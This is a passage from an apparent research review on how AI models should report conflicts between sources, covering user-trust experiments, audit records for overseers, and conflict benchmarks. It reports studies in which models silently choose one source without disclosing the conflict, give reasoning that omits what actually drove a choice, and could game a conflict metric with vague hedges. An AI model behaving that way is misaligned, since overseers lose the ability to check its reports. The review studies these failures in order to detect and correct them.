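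The closest existing test found no benefit. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two documents as evidence. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group got explanations of why the system was certain or uncertain, including conflicts in the evidence. A second got ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third got no explanations.

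The groups used wrong verdicts 32.1%, 39.5% and 35.5% of the time, respectively, and explanation type had no significant effect on how much people relied on the system. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The explanations were also hard to read. In one, participants read that the system was less certain because the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. One participant found the system "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. A plain sentence about why two sources differ might work better.

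More encouragingly, 64% of participants in the same experiment opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The documents were on the same page as the verdict, one click away. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of the group without them opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests putting the decisive passage from each source in the answer or directly beneath it.

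Other ways of making people cautious have also changed attitudes more than decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when using the interface, by 0.44 standard deviations, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that risk warnings lowered trust in AI health answers but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. Average confidence was slightly lower with a warning (3.85 on a five-point scale) than without one (3.97). A general reminder that AI makes mistakes does not replace telling users what the sources disagree about.

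### What it costs to report a conflict

Reporting a conflict can leave people feeling less able to decide. In September 2026, Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, each with an AI summary and four customer reviews (*First Impressions*, 2026). The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative. Participants indicated that they had enough information to decide in 89.3% of responses when the two agreed, but in only 80.6% when they conflicted.

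The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they classified the responses by hand. A drop of about nine points seems modest and isn't necessarily bad, since people who have just read that a camera is both excellent and unreliable should want to know more. Some asked for sensible things, such as the full distribution of ratings or more reviews from the other side.

Research on health news suggests a more serious harm. In 2014, Rebekah Nagler reported that Americans who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as fish, coffee and wine were more confused about nutrition. There were also signs that this confusion led people to doubt advice that nobody seriously disputes, such as eating vegetables and exercising. *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers* later found a similar pattern in Britain. People who were more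 confused tended to feel more "backlash", a general resentment of nutrition advice, and those who felt more backlash tended to eat less fruit and vegetables.

These surveys can't establish that the contradictions caused the confusion, because people who are already confused may notice or remember more contradictions. Self-reports also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*, a 2020 survey by Nagler and colleagues, asked detailed questions about disagreement before a general one, and warns that this order may have inflated the figure for the general question.

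Many people would encounter contradictions between sources even if an assistant didn't mention them. According to the review *Conflicting health information*, 72% of American adults report medium to high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition. An assistant could reduce their confusion by explaining a contradiction they have already met, but reporting every trivial difference may well add to it.

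Experiments give firmer evidence that people dislike contradictions more than vagueness. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked 100 British and American adults to imagine choices such as buying a new medicine. In one version, two bloggers both said that the medicine helps 30% to 70% of patients. In the other, one said 30% and the other said 70%. Across four such scenarios, participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed on the range and 24 when they contradicted each other. Participants also found the options less attractive when the figures conflicted, judging them on average to be as good as a known 38% chance, compared with 45% for the vague range.

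In a second experiment, with 195 people, better credentials reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When the sources were doctors, their credibility still fell from 62 to 51. In a third experiment, the negative effect on people's preferences shrank when the team neutralized the loss of credibility. An assistant could try something similar by explaining that two good reviews differ because they studied different people, if it has evidence for this. But if one source has made an obvious mistake, people are right to lose trust in it.

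If one source gives 30% and another gives 70%, merging them into "30% to 70%" would make the answer more pleasant to read, but the user would think that each source gave an uncertain estimate, when both gave precise figures and at least one was wrong.

### How to express doubt

People who publish statistics often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

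The table shows the combined effect on trust, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range may slightly lower trust in a number, but not in its source. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty. The pattern was similar for contested figures on migration, whatever readers thought of migration. In an experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later found much the same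 for COVID-19 figures, with 10,519 participants.

These results are among the most solid in this area, but they concern uncertainty about one number from one source. They may not hold for two sources that contradict each other, which Zhu's participants disliked more than a shared range. Readers also need help interpreting the size of a range. In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. An assistant should therefore explain what the range means for the decision. "Somewhere between 15% fewer and 39% more fractures" is accurate for the 2017 review, but "this could hide a small benefit, though not one of 30%" is easier to use.

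Confidence labels are a less reliable way to express doubt. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answers carried different signs of high or low confidence, and one version of the drug answer warned that "not all the sources I checked agree". Among participants who saw such signs, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference. A label can therefore affect how accurate people think an answer is as much as its actual accuracy does, at least when they can't judge the answer themselves.

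Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer mattered. A wrong answer lowered their trust sharply, and a confident mistake reduced it more than a cautious correct answer did. This gives an assistant a practical reason not to exaggerate its confidence.

The team also interviewed eight users, who understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. An assistant that says "I think 1284 is about twice as likely as 1312, because the charter supports it" therefore leaves less room for misunderstanding than one that says "I'm 65% confident."

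A first-person hedge can also be useful. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers. This is consistent with the findings about ranges, because verbal doubt lowers trust more than a range does, which helps when the answer is wrong but hurts when it is good. An assistant should use such phrases only for answers it is unsure about.

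### Which wording has evidence behind it

None of these experiments compared the four answers about calcium and vitamin D, or any very similar answers, so the case for each part of a conflict report has to rest on studies of other situations.

| Wording | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Naming and linking sources | Good: a randomized experiment with AI answers, though few people click |
| Giving a range for an uncertain number | Good for a single source, untested for conflicting ones |
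| Hedging in the first person | Fair: it reduces reliance on wrong answers, but the exact phrasing matters |
| Showing the decisive passage | Indirect: people open evidence more often when it is on the page |
| Putting the lean first | Indirect: early information can have more influence, right or wrong |
| Explaining why the sources differ | Plausible, but one test of awkward explanations found no benefit |
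| Saying what to do in the meantime | Plausible and apparently untested |

In the Amazon experiment, an AI summary moved people's opinion of a product about half a point more, on a five-point scale, when it came before the customer reviews than when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Readers may therefore give more weight to the view the assistant leans toward if it comes first than if it comes at the end. Putting that view first is fine if the assistant has good grounds for it, but if the evidence is close to even, it's safer to begin with the disagreement.

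Despite the weaker results, reporting conflicts may still help the few users who know more than the assistant. Most of these experiments measured average effects among ordinary people answering questions about things they knew little about, and averages can hide a benefit to a few. The used-car experiment offers a little support for this, since participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice.

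An assistant can also shorten the report without losing much. For the 70-year-old mother, it might write: "Probably not, if she lives at home. A 2017 review of people in that situation found no fewer hip fractures, though a 2016 review that included nursing home residents found 30% fewer. Check with her doctor if she has osteoporosis or low vitamin D." The number of trials and the confidence intervals can go behind a link, but the advice about osteoporosis has to stay in the answer because it might change what the mother should do, and most people never open the link.

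## Leaving a record that overseers can check

An answer short enough for a user leaves out much of what an overseer needs. An overseer is a person or system that checks an assistant's work without redoing it, such as an auditor, a supervisor or a developer. Overseers usually open each cited source and see whether it supports the claim. If an assistant silently chose 1284 as Elmsted's founding year and cited the national register, the overseer will find 1284 there and approve the answer. This check can catch an invented citation, but the overseer would have to repeat the search to learn that the county register gives 1312, or why the assistant preferred 1284.

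*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how a wrong answer could pass an overseer's check. It contains 100 research tasks, such as finding the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain day and delivered all its March shipments on time. The answer to each task follows from several business records, but no single document states it. When the researchers added one document that stated a wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. In the run that the researchers examined more closely, GPT-5.4 had retrieved at least one of the true records in every task. An overseer who opened only the added document would find the model's wrong answer stated there.

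### How an early choice becomes a premise

The problem grows when an assistant works through many steps and builds on its own notes. Suppose Elmsted's council asks for a plan for the town's 750th anniversary:

1. The assistant finds both registers, prefers the national one and notes "Founding year: 1284".
2. It adds 750 years and sets the celebration for 2034.
3. It draws up a budget and picks a heritage fund that pays out in time for 2034.
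4. It passes its notes to a second AI system, which writes the text for an exhibition about the charter of 1284.
5. The final report recommends 2034 and cites the national register for the founding year.

The year 1312 no longer appears after the first step. The budget, the fund and the exhibition fit together because they share one unexamined premise, but their agreement makes the plan look well checked.

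In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by research agents, which are assistants that search and read over many steps. Experts marked the steps that introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported claim, and found at least one in 67.7% of the runs. One task asked which fruits in a painting by Janet Fish also appeared on an ocean liner's breakfast menu. The correct answer was pears and bananas, but the agent treated a partial description of the painting as complete and listed its fruits as watermelon, pears and lemons. It later ran searches about pears and bananas but never reconsidered the list. It concluded that the painting had no bananas and that the question was probably about a different painting.

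A correct final answer doesn't rule out such errors, since 36.9% of the successful runs contained one too. The agents used models from 2025, so the rates may be lower now.

Models often keep an early conclusion after later evidence contradicts it. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason from one version of a passage and then answer from another that contradicted it. When the models continued from their own earlier reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 66% to 87% of cases. When they received the same reasoning in a new request, followed by the current passage, they followed the passage far more often. On one set of questions, the share of gpt-oss-20b's answers that followed the passage rose from 24% to 78%. Letting the models reason again also worked in most cases, but telling them to verify the earlier reasoning did not. Most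 of these models were small, though a larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed the current passage in only 58% of conflicts when it answered in a new request.

For two of the models, the last line of the reasoning was almost as useful as the whole text. If the same is true of an assistant's notes, a doubt noted only in the middle probably won't affect the later steps. The assistant should therefore include the doubt in the conclusion, as in "Founding year: 1284 (county register: 1312)".

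Records are also harder to check when several agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that the final reports of one multi-agent system sometimes cited an agent's notes instead of the source documents. An overseer who follows such a citation finds a summary that may already omit the rejected source.

### Recognizing a conflict without reporting it

An assistant may stay silent about a conflict that it can recognize. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, tested this with conflicting instructions. They assigned five small or mid-sized models two opposing personas at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs were:

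- a helpful and a cautious assistant
- a quantitative analyst and a plain-language explainer
- a buyer and a seller
- a supportive ally and a critic
- a risk-taker and a risk-avoider
- a conservative and a progressive
- a Kantian, who judges acts by moral rules, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences
- an introvert and an extravert

For each pair, the models answered 20 ordinary questions and one direct question about whether the two roles were compatible. The team varied the wording and order of the instructions, and another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, classified the answers.

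| What the models did | Share |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the conflict when asked directly | 72% |
| Acknowledged it openly in an ordinary answer | 22% |
| Only mentioned some tension in an ordinary answer | 36% |
| Answered mainly from one persona | 45% |
| Blended the two into a compromise | 30% |
| Answered for each persona separately | 23% |
| Refused or asked which persona to follow | 2% |

The remaining 42% of ordinary answers didn't mention any tension. Many of the compromises also favored one side. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated each answer on a five-point scale between the two personas and placed 35% of the compromises off center. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned toward the buyer. A second judge, GLM-5.2, put 54% of all compromises off center, so the exact share is uncertain. Listing the personas separately in the instructions produced more answers that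 kept them apart, while merging their traits into one description produced more one-sided answers.

The 22% is not an estimate of how often assistants disclose conflicts between sources. This study tests conflicting instructions rather than conflicting documents, and no evidence could show that the buyer is right and the seller is wrong. The prompts also told the models to answer in the first person as the assigned character, so pointing out a contradiction would have meant stepping out of that role.

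Two lessons probably carry over. A model that recognizes a conflict when asked may still not mention it while doing a task, so an overseer shouldn't rely on a good score for spotting contradictions. An answer that sounds balanced can also favor one side, so the overseer needs to know which side the assistant chose.

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) provides direct evidence for the first lesson when facts conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak inserted contradictions into American tax cases, such as a statement that a couple filed both jointly and separately. The four most accurate of the six models tested gave the same answer as for the original case 63% to 76% of the time. When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. However, in the calculation task the models could only return an amount or leave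 the answer blank, so they could not give a figure and also mention the problem.

Assistants that act on a user's behalf often have no room for an explanation either. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* gave three open-weight models a user's saved preferences and a developer's procedure that contradicted each other, for example about which server to use. The model resolved the conflict by calling a tool in 887 runs, and it wrote no text in 98.8% of those. Across all 1,383 runs, the model disclosed nothing in 89%, although the keyword rule used to detect disclosures may have missed some.

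One of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, stopped to ask the user in 31 of 79 written responses. With a rule that the developer's procedure always takes priority, it did so in 11 of 53. A developer who settles conflicts with such a rule may therefore get fewer warnings about them. If the assistant kept a separate record, it could disclose a conflict there even when its only output is a command.

### Whether written reasoning shows how a model chose

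Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not show an overseer why a model accepted or rejected a source. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on 200 questions, using documents that contradicted the correct answer. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. The reasoning for the opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, when a document called Tsutomu Seki a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about a Japanese astronomer under both prompts but accepted the document's claim under only one.

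This doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. Two texts about the same astronomer will be similar, and one sentence that rejects the document can reverse the conclusion without changing the score much. One prompt also included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge, which is a good reason for a different answer. But an overseer who reads a page of accurate facts about Seki still learns little about why the model used one source over the other.

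Jeripity Venkata recommends paying more attention to the model's stated confidence. For obscure facts, models that gave lower ratings were more likely to follow the document. The ratings were also related to whether a model already knew the fact, but this explained only about 2% of their variation. A record should include the model's stated confidence, but an overseer shouldn't rely on it much.

A model's reasoning can also contain information that its answer omits. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the answer the hint suggested.

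| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share for "reasoning only" ranged from 19.6% with Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% with Step-3.5-Flash. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which long reasoning can contain by chance, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap, but it is a companion study of the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

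Neither experiment used two retrieved documents that contradict each other. The results suggest that developers should keep the assistant's reasoning, because it may mention an influence that the answer leaves out, but that overseers shouldn't assume the reasoning gives the real reason for a choice.

### What a conflict record contains

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that ordinary logs list searches, retrieved papers and executed code, but not how the evidence led to a conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A conflict record captures this information for one kind of decision, how to handle a contradiction between sources. The assistant should write the entry when it makes the decision, before later steps depend on that decision.

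| Field | Entry for Elmsted |
|---|---|
| Question | What is Elmsted's founding year? |
| Sources and dates | National register (1998), from a 1390 copy of the charter; county register (undated), probably from a local history of 1874 |
| What each says | 1284; 1312 |
| Type of conflict | Factual; both use the same definition of founding |
| Choice | 1284 |
| Reason | The charter is closer to the event, and the county register cites no document |
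| Confidence | 65% |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that the council forged the charter, or an older document that gives 1312 |
| Later steps that use it | Anniversary date, budget, exhibition text |

The last field comes from the "claim ledger" that Wang and colleagues use to trace errors. The ledger lists the later steps that rely on each claim, so if a historian proves the charter a forgery, the council can see at once what it has to change. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) also proposes recording the model's version and the exact input, both of which software can add automatically.

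The closest human equivalent to a conflict record is the documentation of a systematic review. Reviewers who follow PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist, name the studies that seemed to qualify but that they excluded, and explain why. Readers can then disagree with a particular exclusion without repeating the whole search. A conflict record has the same advantage, and it also gives the reason for each decision, which an editor's critical apparatus usually omits.

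The main difference is that reviewers set their criteria in advance, while an assistant usually sees both answers first and can find a respectable reason for either. It could prefer the national register in one case because the register relies on an older document, then prefer a different source in the next case because that source is newer.

A developer can reduce this freedom by writing the rules in advance and requiring the assistant to record which rule it used in each entry. Overseers can then compare entries. If the assistant cites "more recent" whenever that rule favors a government source and "closer to the event" whenever that rule does, overseers will be able to see the pattern across a hundred entries, even if each reason sounds sensible alone.

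### What a record adds to an audit

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 250 of which rest on conflicting sources. There is no good estimate of how often assistants disclose conflicts between documents, so assume the 22% rate that Lee and colleagues found for conflicts between instructions. The assistant then discloses 55 conflicts and leaves 195 undisclosed. An overseer who repeats the research behind 50 randomly chosen answers (5%) will find about ten of the undisclosed conflicts and miss the other 185.

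Ten cases in a sample of 50 are enough to show that the assistant has a problem, and the overseer could estimate from them that between 11% and 33% of all answers leave out a conflict. But a random check is a poor way to find the specific wrong answers. If the assistant chose the wrong source in 10% of the 250 conflicts, it made 25 mistakes. A random sample of 50 answers would contain 1.25 of them on average, and would have a 27% chance of containing none.

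With a complete record of conflicts, the overseer can pick all 50 answers from the 250 conflicts and expect to find five mistakes for the same amount of work. Starting with the choices that could do the most harm would make the check even more useful.

A real record will be incomplete, because an assistant can't log a conflict it didn't notice and may fail to log others. The overseer should still choose some answers at random. For example, 40 answers from the record and ten chosen at random from the full 1,000 would contain about 4.25 mistakes on average. Ten random answers are too few to reveal much in one audit, but over many audits they would show how many conflicts are missing from the record.

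### Unread logs and unreliable reasons

Even a useful record can be too long. At two minutes per entry, reading all 250 would take more than eight hours, and most overseers would soon start to skim. The assistant should log only conflicts that could change the answer or a later step, so it can usually leave out a one-day difference in a television schedule. It should list the highest-stakes conflicts first.

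Other AI systems can do some of the reading. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes audit agents that can search the log of a research project but can't change or rerun the research. But finding the origin of a mistake is difficult. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models that read an agent's steps identified the first harmful step in only 10% to 16% of runs, which rose to 20% to 24% with the claim ledger. These models had to reconstruct the ledger afterwards, so entries written at the time might help more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

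A model's account of its choice may be wrong, as the experiments on written reasoning suggest. Letting the model write as little of the record as possible would partly solve this. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software records every action in a log and never changes earlier entries. A developer could use the same method to record which sources an assistant opened, when, and what they contained. The model would then need to add only its interpretation, such as the type of conflict, the reason for its choice and its confidence.

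An overseer can test the assistant's stated reason by using the field that records what would reverse its choice. If the Elmsted entry says that proof the charter was forged would do so, the overseer can give the assistant a mock report of the forgery and run the question again. If the assistant still answers "1284" with the same confidence, it probably relied on the charter less than it recorded. If it switches to 1312, the charter evidently matters to its choice, though the record may omit other influences.

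## Testing and training a model to handle conflicts

Checking whether a model's recorded reason for a choice was its real one tests only that choice. To learn how a model handles conflicts in general, a developer needs many questions with known conflicts and a way to score the answers.

### Four errors to count

| Error | Example for Elmsted | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed conflict | "1284." | Questions with known conflicts |
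| Invented conflict | "One source says 1284, but another says the late 13th century." | Questions whose sources agree |
| Wrong adjudication | "1312. The national register gives 1284, but that must be a typing error." | Questions with a known right answer |
| Misrepresented disagreement | "The town was founded in 1284 and got its walls in 1312." | A check of what the answer attributes to each source |

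An evaluator should report a separate rate for each type of error, because a model can avoid one type by making more of another. A model that ended every answer with "sources disagree" would never miss a conflict, but it would invent one whenever the sources agreed.

Early tests could not catch a model that reported conflicts where there were none. In 2024, Yufang Hou and colleagues built WikiContradict from contradictions in Wikipedia. According to *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), each of WikiContradict's 253 questions came with two short passages that contradicted each other. Using real contradictions was an advantage over planting them, but a model that reported a conflict every time would have made no mistakes.

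To measure how often a model resolves a contradiction wrongly, test designers often plant the error themselves, as Pham and Tran did in GRACE. Test designers should also set ordinary tasks instead of asking whether the sources agree, because Lee and colleagues found that models acknowledged conflicting instructions much more often when asked directly.

### Why one supporting document earns full marks

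Most factuality scores can't detect a missed conflict. FActScore, a well-known example from 2023, splits an answer into short claims and calculates the share that the reference documents support. It treats the documents as a single source, so support from any one of them is enough. The national register gives 1284 and the county register gives 1312, so either answer alone would get a perfect score.

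ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the documents apart:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

The results give two scores, and lower is better for both. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that are conflicted. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average of C/(S + C) over all claims, where S is the number of documents that support a claim and C is the number that contradict it.

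In the paper's main example, an answer contains six claims. Each has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would be 1.0. But four of the six also have a contradicting document, so the Count is 4/6, or 0.67. The Ratio is 0.38.

The Ratio distinguishes cases that have the same Count. In another example, a model writes that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supports this and five contradict it, so the Count is 1 and the Ratio is 5/6, or 0.83. If five documents had supported the claim and one had contradicted it, the Count would still be 1, but the Ratio would be 1/6, or 0.17.

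An answer with 20 claims and ten documents requires 200 comparisons, which take time. Scoring is therefore more practical for a test set than for every answer an assistant gives.

### Whether hedging can fool the score

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. This rule is meant to reward answers such as "coffee can improve alertness but may disrupt sleep", which a page about either effect would support, but it also creates a loophole. The table applies the definitions to Elmsted, with the two registers as the only documents.

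| Answer | FActScore | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1284" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "1312" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "1298", which neither register gives | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The national register gives 1284, but the county register gives 1312", scored as one claim | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into two claims | 1 | up to 1 | up to 0.5 |
| "Elmsted dates from the Middle Ages" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The vague last answer gets perfect scores, although it is useless to the town council. The invented year also gets a perfect Count, because an unsupported claim isn't conflicted. An evaluator should therefore never use the Count alone. The good report gets either a perfect score or the same score as silent resolution, depending on how the language model splits the report.

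"1284" and "1312" get identical scores, so ConflictScore can't detect when an assistant sides with the wrong source. It also penalizes an assistant for siding with the right one, even when the assistant is open about its choice. "Vaccines do not cause autism" would count as a conflicted claim if the CDC's new page were among the documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats all documents as equally reliable.

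A stricter version without partial support barely changed accuracy on 100 test items, from 92% to 93%. Because the test items contain one-sided claims such as "Infinite scrolling is a good web design technique", the comparison doesn't show whether a model could lower its score by hedging.

Their experiment with balanced prompts is better evidence. Asking GPT-5.4-Mini to hedge and acknowledge different viewpoints barely lowered its average Count, from 0.513 to 0.504. A longer list of rules lowered it only to 0.502. With Qwen3-32B, the longer list raised the average from 0.539 to 0.558. The team suspects that the rules about attribution produced more sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y", which the software split into one-sided claims.

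Ordinary hedging therefore doesn't seem to make the score misleading. But training a model to lower the score could encourage vague claims, because they would be an easy way to succeed. A developer can guard against this by also checking that the answer contains each specific value in dispute, such as both of Elmsted's years.

### How many alarms are true

ConflictScore can only be as accurate as the labels it gives each document. To test this labeling, Liu and colleagues combined existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 items. Each item pairs a claim with several documents, and the model must decide whether the documents conflict over the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 90% of the 1,280 items with conflicts and 98% of the 1,013 without.

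More than half of these items contain a conflict, far more than an assistant would normally meet. When conflicts are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 items, and 5% contain a conflict. At the rates above, the software finds about 450 of the 500 conflicts and raises 216 false alarms on the other 9,500 items (2.3%). Only 450 of the 666 alarms, or 68%, are true.

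The 5% in this example is close to the rate of contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found within Wikipedia, and 25% is the share of factual questions with conflicting Google results. The table shows both percentages, first with the error rates for all of ConflictBench and then with the rates for ConflictingQA, its subset that uses real web pages on contested questions.

| Error rates from | Items with a conflict | Conflicts found | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
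|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ConflictBench | 25% | 2,252 | 170 | 93% |
| All of ConflictBench | 5% | 450 | 216 | 68% |
| Real web pages | 25% | 2,338 | 1,234 | 65% |
| Real web pages | 5% | 468 | 1,563 | 23% |

The results for web pages are much worse because the software raised false alarms on 13 of the 79 conflict-free items there. Most other conflict-free items in ConflictBench are easy because they combine one supporting document with two random documents on other subjects. With only 79 items, the true rate of false alarms on web pages could be from about 10% to 26%.

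The software may be better than these figures suggest. When the team rechecked 50 of the software's errors, 28 turned out to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. But another 11 occurred because a page contained statements on both sides, as long web pages often do. One page, for example, reports that some experts think cats can read human emotions, then concludes that cats can't read minds.

ConflictBench also counts some apparent conflicts as real. In 291 of its 1,280 conflicts, the documents describe different people, places or things that share a name. ConflictScore may penalize an answer that correctly tells them apart, so if conflicts are rare, a person should check the answers it flags before counting them as the model's errors.

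### Whether the answer conveys the disagreement

NatConfQA, a benchmark that Nachshoni and colleagues published in August 2025, tests how a model's answer handles each disagreement between sources. It draws on two fact-checking collections, one on climate and one on health, in which some evidence supports a claim and other evidence refutes it. Annotators turned these claims into 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. They also marked which pairs of answers conflict, because a question can have three answers, only two of which are incompatible.

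The models read about six passages per question and had to answer in one sentence. A language model then calculated the share of conflicting pairs that each answer clearly presented as conflicting. With a plain prompt, this share ranged from 37.8% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for o3. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well do better.

The team then added a sentence to the prompt asking the models to indicate which answers conflict and to stay neutral. The share rose by 7.5 to 27.6 points, reaching 65.4% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for o3. On questions without a conflict, the combined measure of correctness and completeness fell by about one point or less for three of the four models tested, and by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-R1.

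Asking models to mention conflicts helped a lot on NatConfQA, but asking for balance hardly changed ConflictScore. This is probably mainly because NatConfQA gives credit to an answer that presents one side and then the other, while ConflictScore may penalize it. The tasks also differ, since one asks for a single sentence and the other for three paragraphs. The small change in ConflictScore is therefore weak evidence that prompts don't work, and developers should try such an instruction before they train a model.

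The instruction helped least on questions with both conflicting and compatible answers. The average share for these rose from 46.0% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 53.1% to 72.9% for open questions whose answers all conflicted. Real search results often contain this mix of conflicting and compatible answers.

The team also examined 160 answers that four models gave under the plain prompt to questions with conflicts, and found errors in 80. Four types of error account for 77% of the faulty answers.

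| Error | Share of faulty answers | Conflicting sources | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses one answer | 42% | Antarctica gains 82 gigatons of ice a year, or loses 220 | It gains 82 |
| Merges the answers | 17% | The world has warmed by 0.45 °C, or by 0.8 °C | It has warmed by between 0.45 and 0.8 °C |
| Invents an explanation | 13% | The world has warmed by 0.45 °C since 1900, or by 0.8 °C | It warmed by 0.45 °C until 1945, and then by 0.8 °C |
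| Doesn't answer | 5% | Greenland loses 200 to 300 gigatons of ice a year, or about 220 | Greenland is a large landmass covered in ice |

The most common error is silent resolution, in which the model gives one source's figure without mentioning that another source disagrees. An invented explanation for the disagreement is harder to catch because it includes both figures, so an answer containing one would pass a test that only looked for the figures. An evaluator has to check how the answer relates the figures to each other.

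The Greenland example also shows a weakness of the benchmark. It is classed as a conflict, but 220 lies between 200 and 300, so both sources can be right. A third person who reviewed 40 questions confirmed 92% of the conflicting pairs, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. They still matter for a high-scoring model, because some of its remaining "errors" may be correct answers.

### Training on reasoning about conflicting documents

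Jain, Mehrishi and colleagues (2025), in *From Facts to Conclusions*, trained models on written examples of how to reason about conflicting documents. Each example gives the model a question and its search results, followed by a response in three stages:

1. For each document, decide whether it supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and quote the passage that matters.
2. Name the type of conflict, using the five categories from CONFLICTS, and explain it, for example by noting that a 2023 study contradicts older ones.
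3. Write an answer that cites the documents, or refuse if none of them supports one.

A GPT-5 model wrote the reasoning and answers, and people reviewed them. The team then fine-tuned a model, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples. The model being trained learned to predict the whole response, including the reasoning, one piece of text at a time. It received no separate reward for being correct or disclosing a conflict.

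In the first results, from December 2025, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct answers from 6.9% to 88.3%, and the share of responses that suited the type of conflict from 7.4% to 72.2%. But the untrained model had refused 41 of the 54 test questions, when only eight called for a refusal. Untrained models also often failed to produce the required format, so much of Qwen's gain probably comes from learning to follow it.

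Mistral-7B, which handled the format better, is a fairer test. Its share of suitable responses rose from 63.0% to 74.1%, or six more responses out of 54. Mistral barely improved at naming the type of conflict, going from 43% to 44%, and Qwen got worse, falling from 42% to 37%. The models seem to have learned how to write a suitable response more than how to identify the type of conflict.

Jain and colleagues published a larger version of the study in November 2026 as *From Evidence to Judgment*, with Mishra as first author. It has 736 test questions. As a control, some models learned from the same examples with only the final answers and no reasoning. The table compares the two kinds of training when models received a short prompt.

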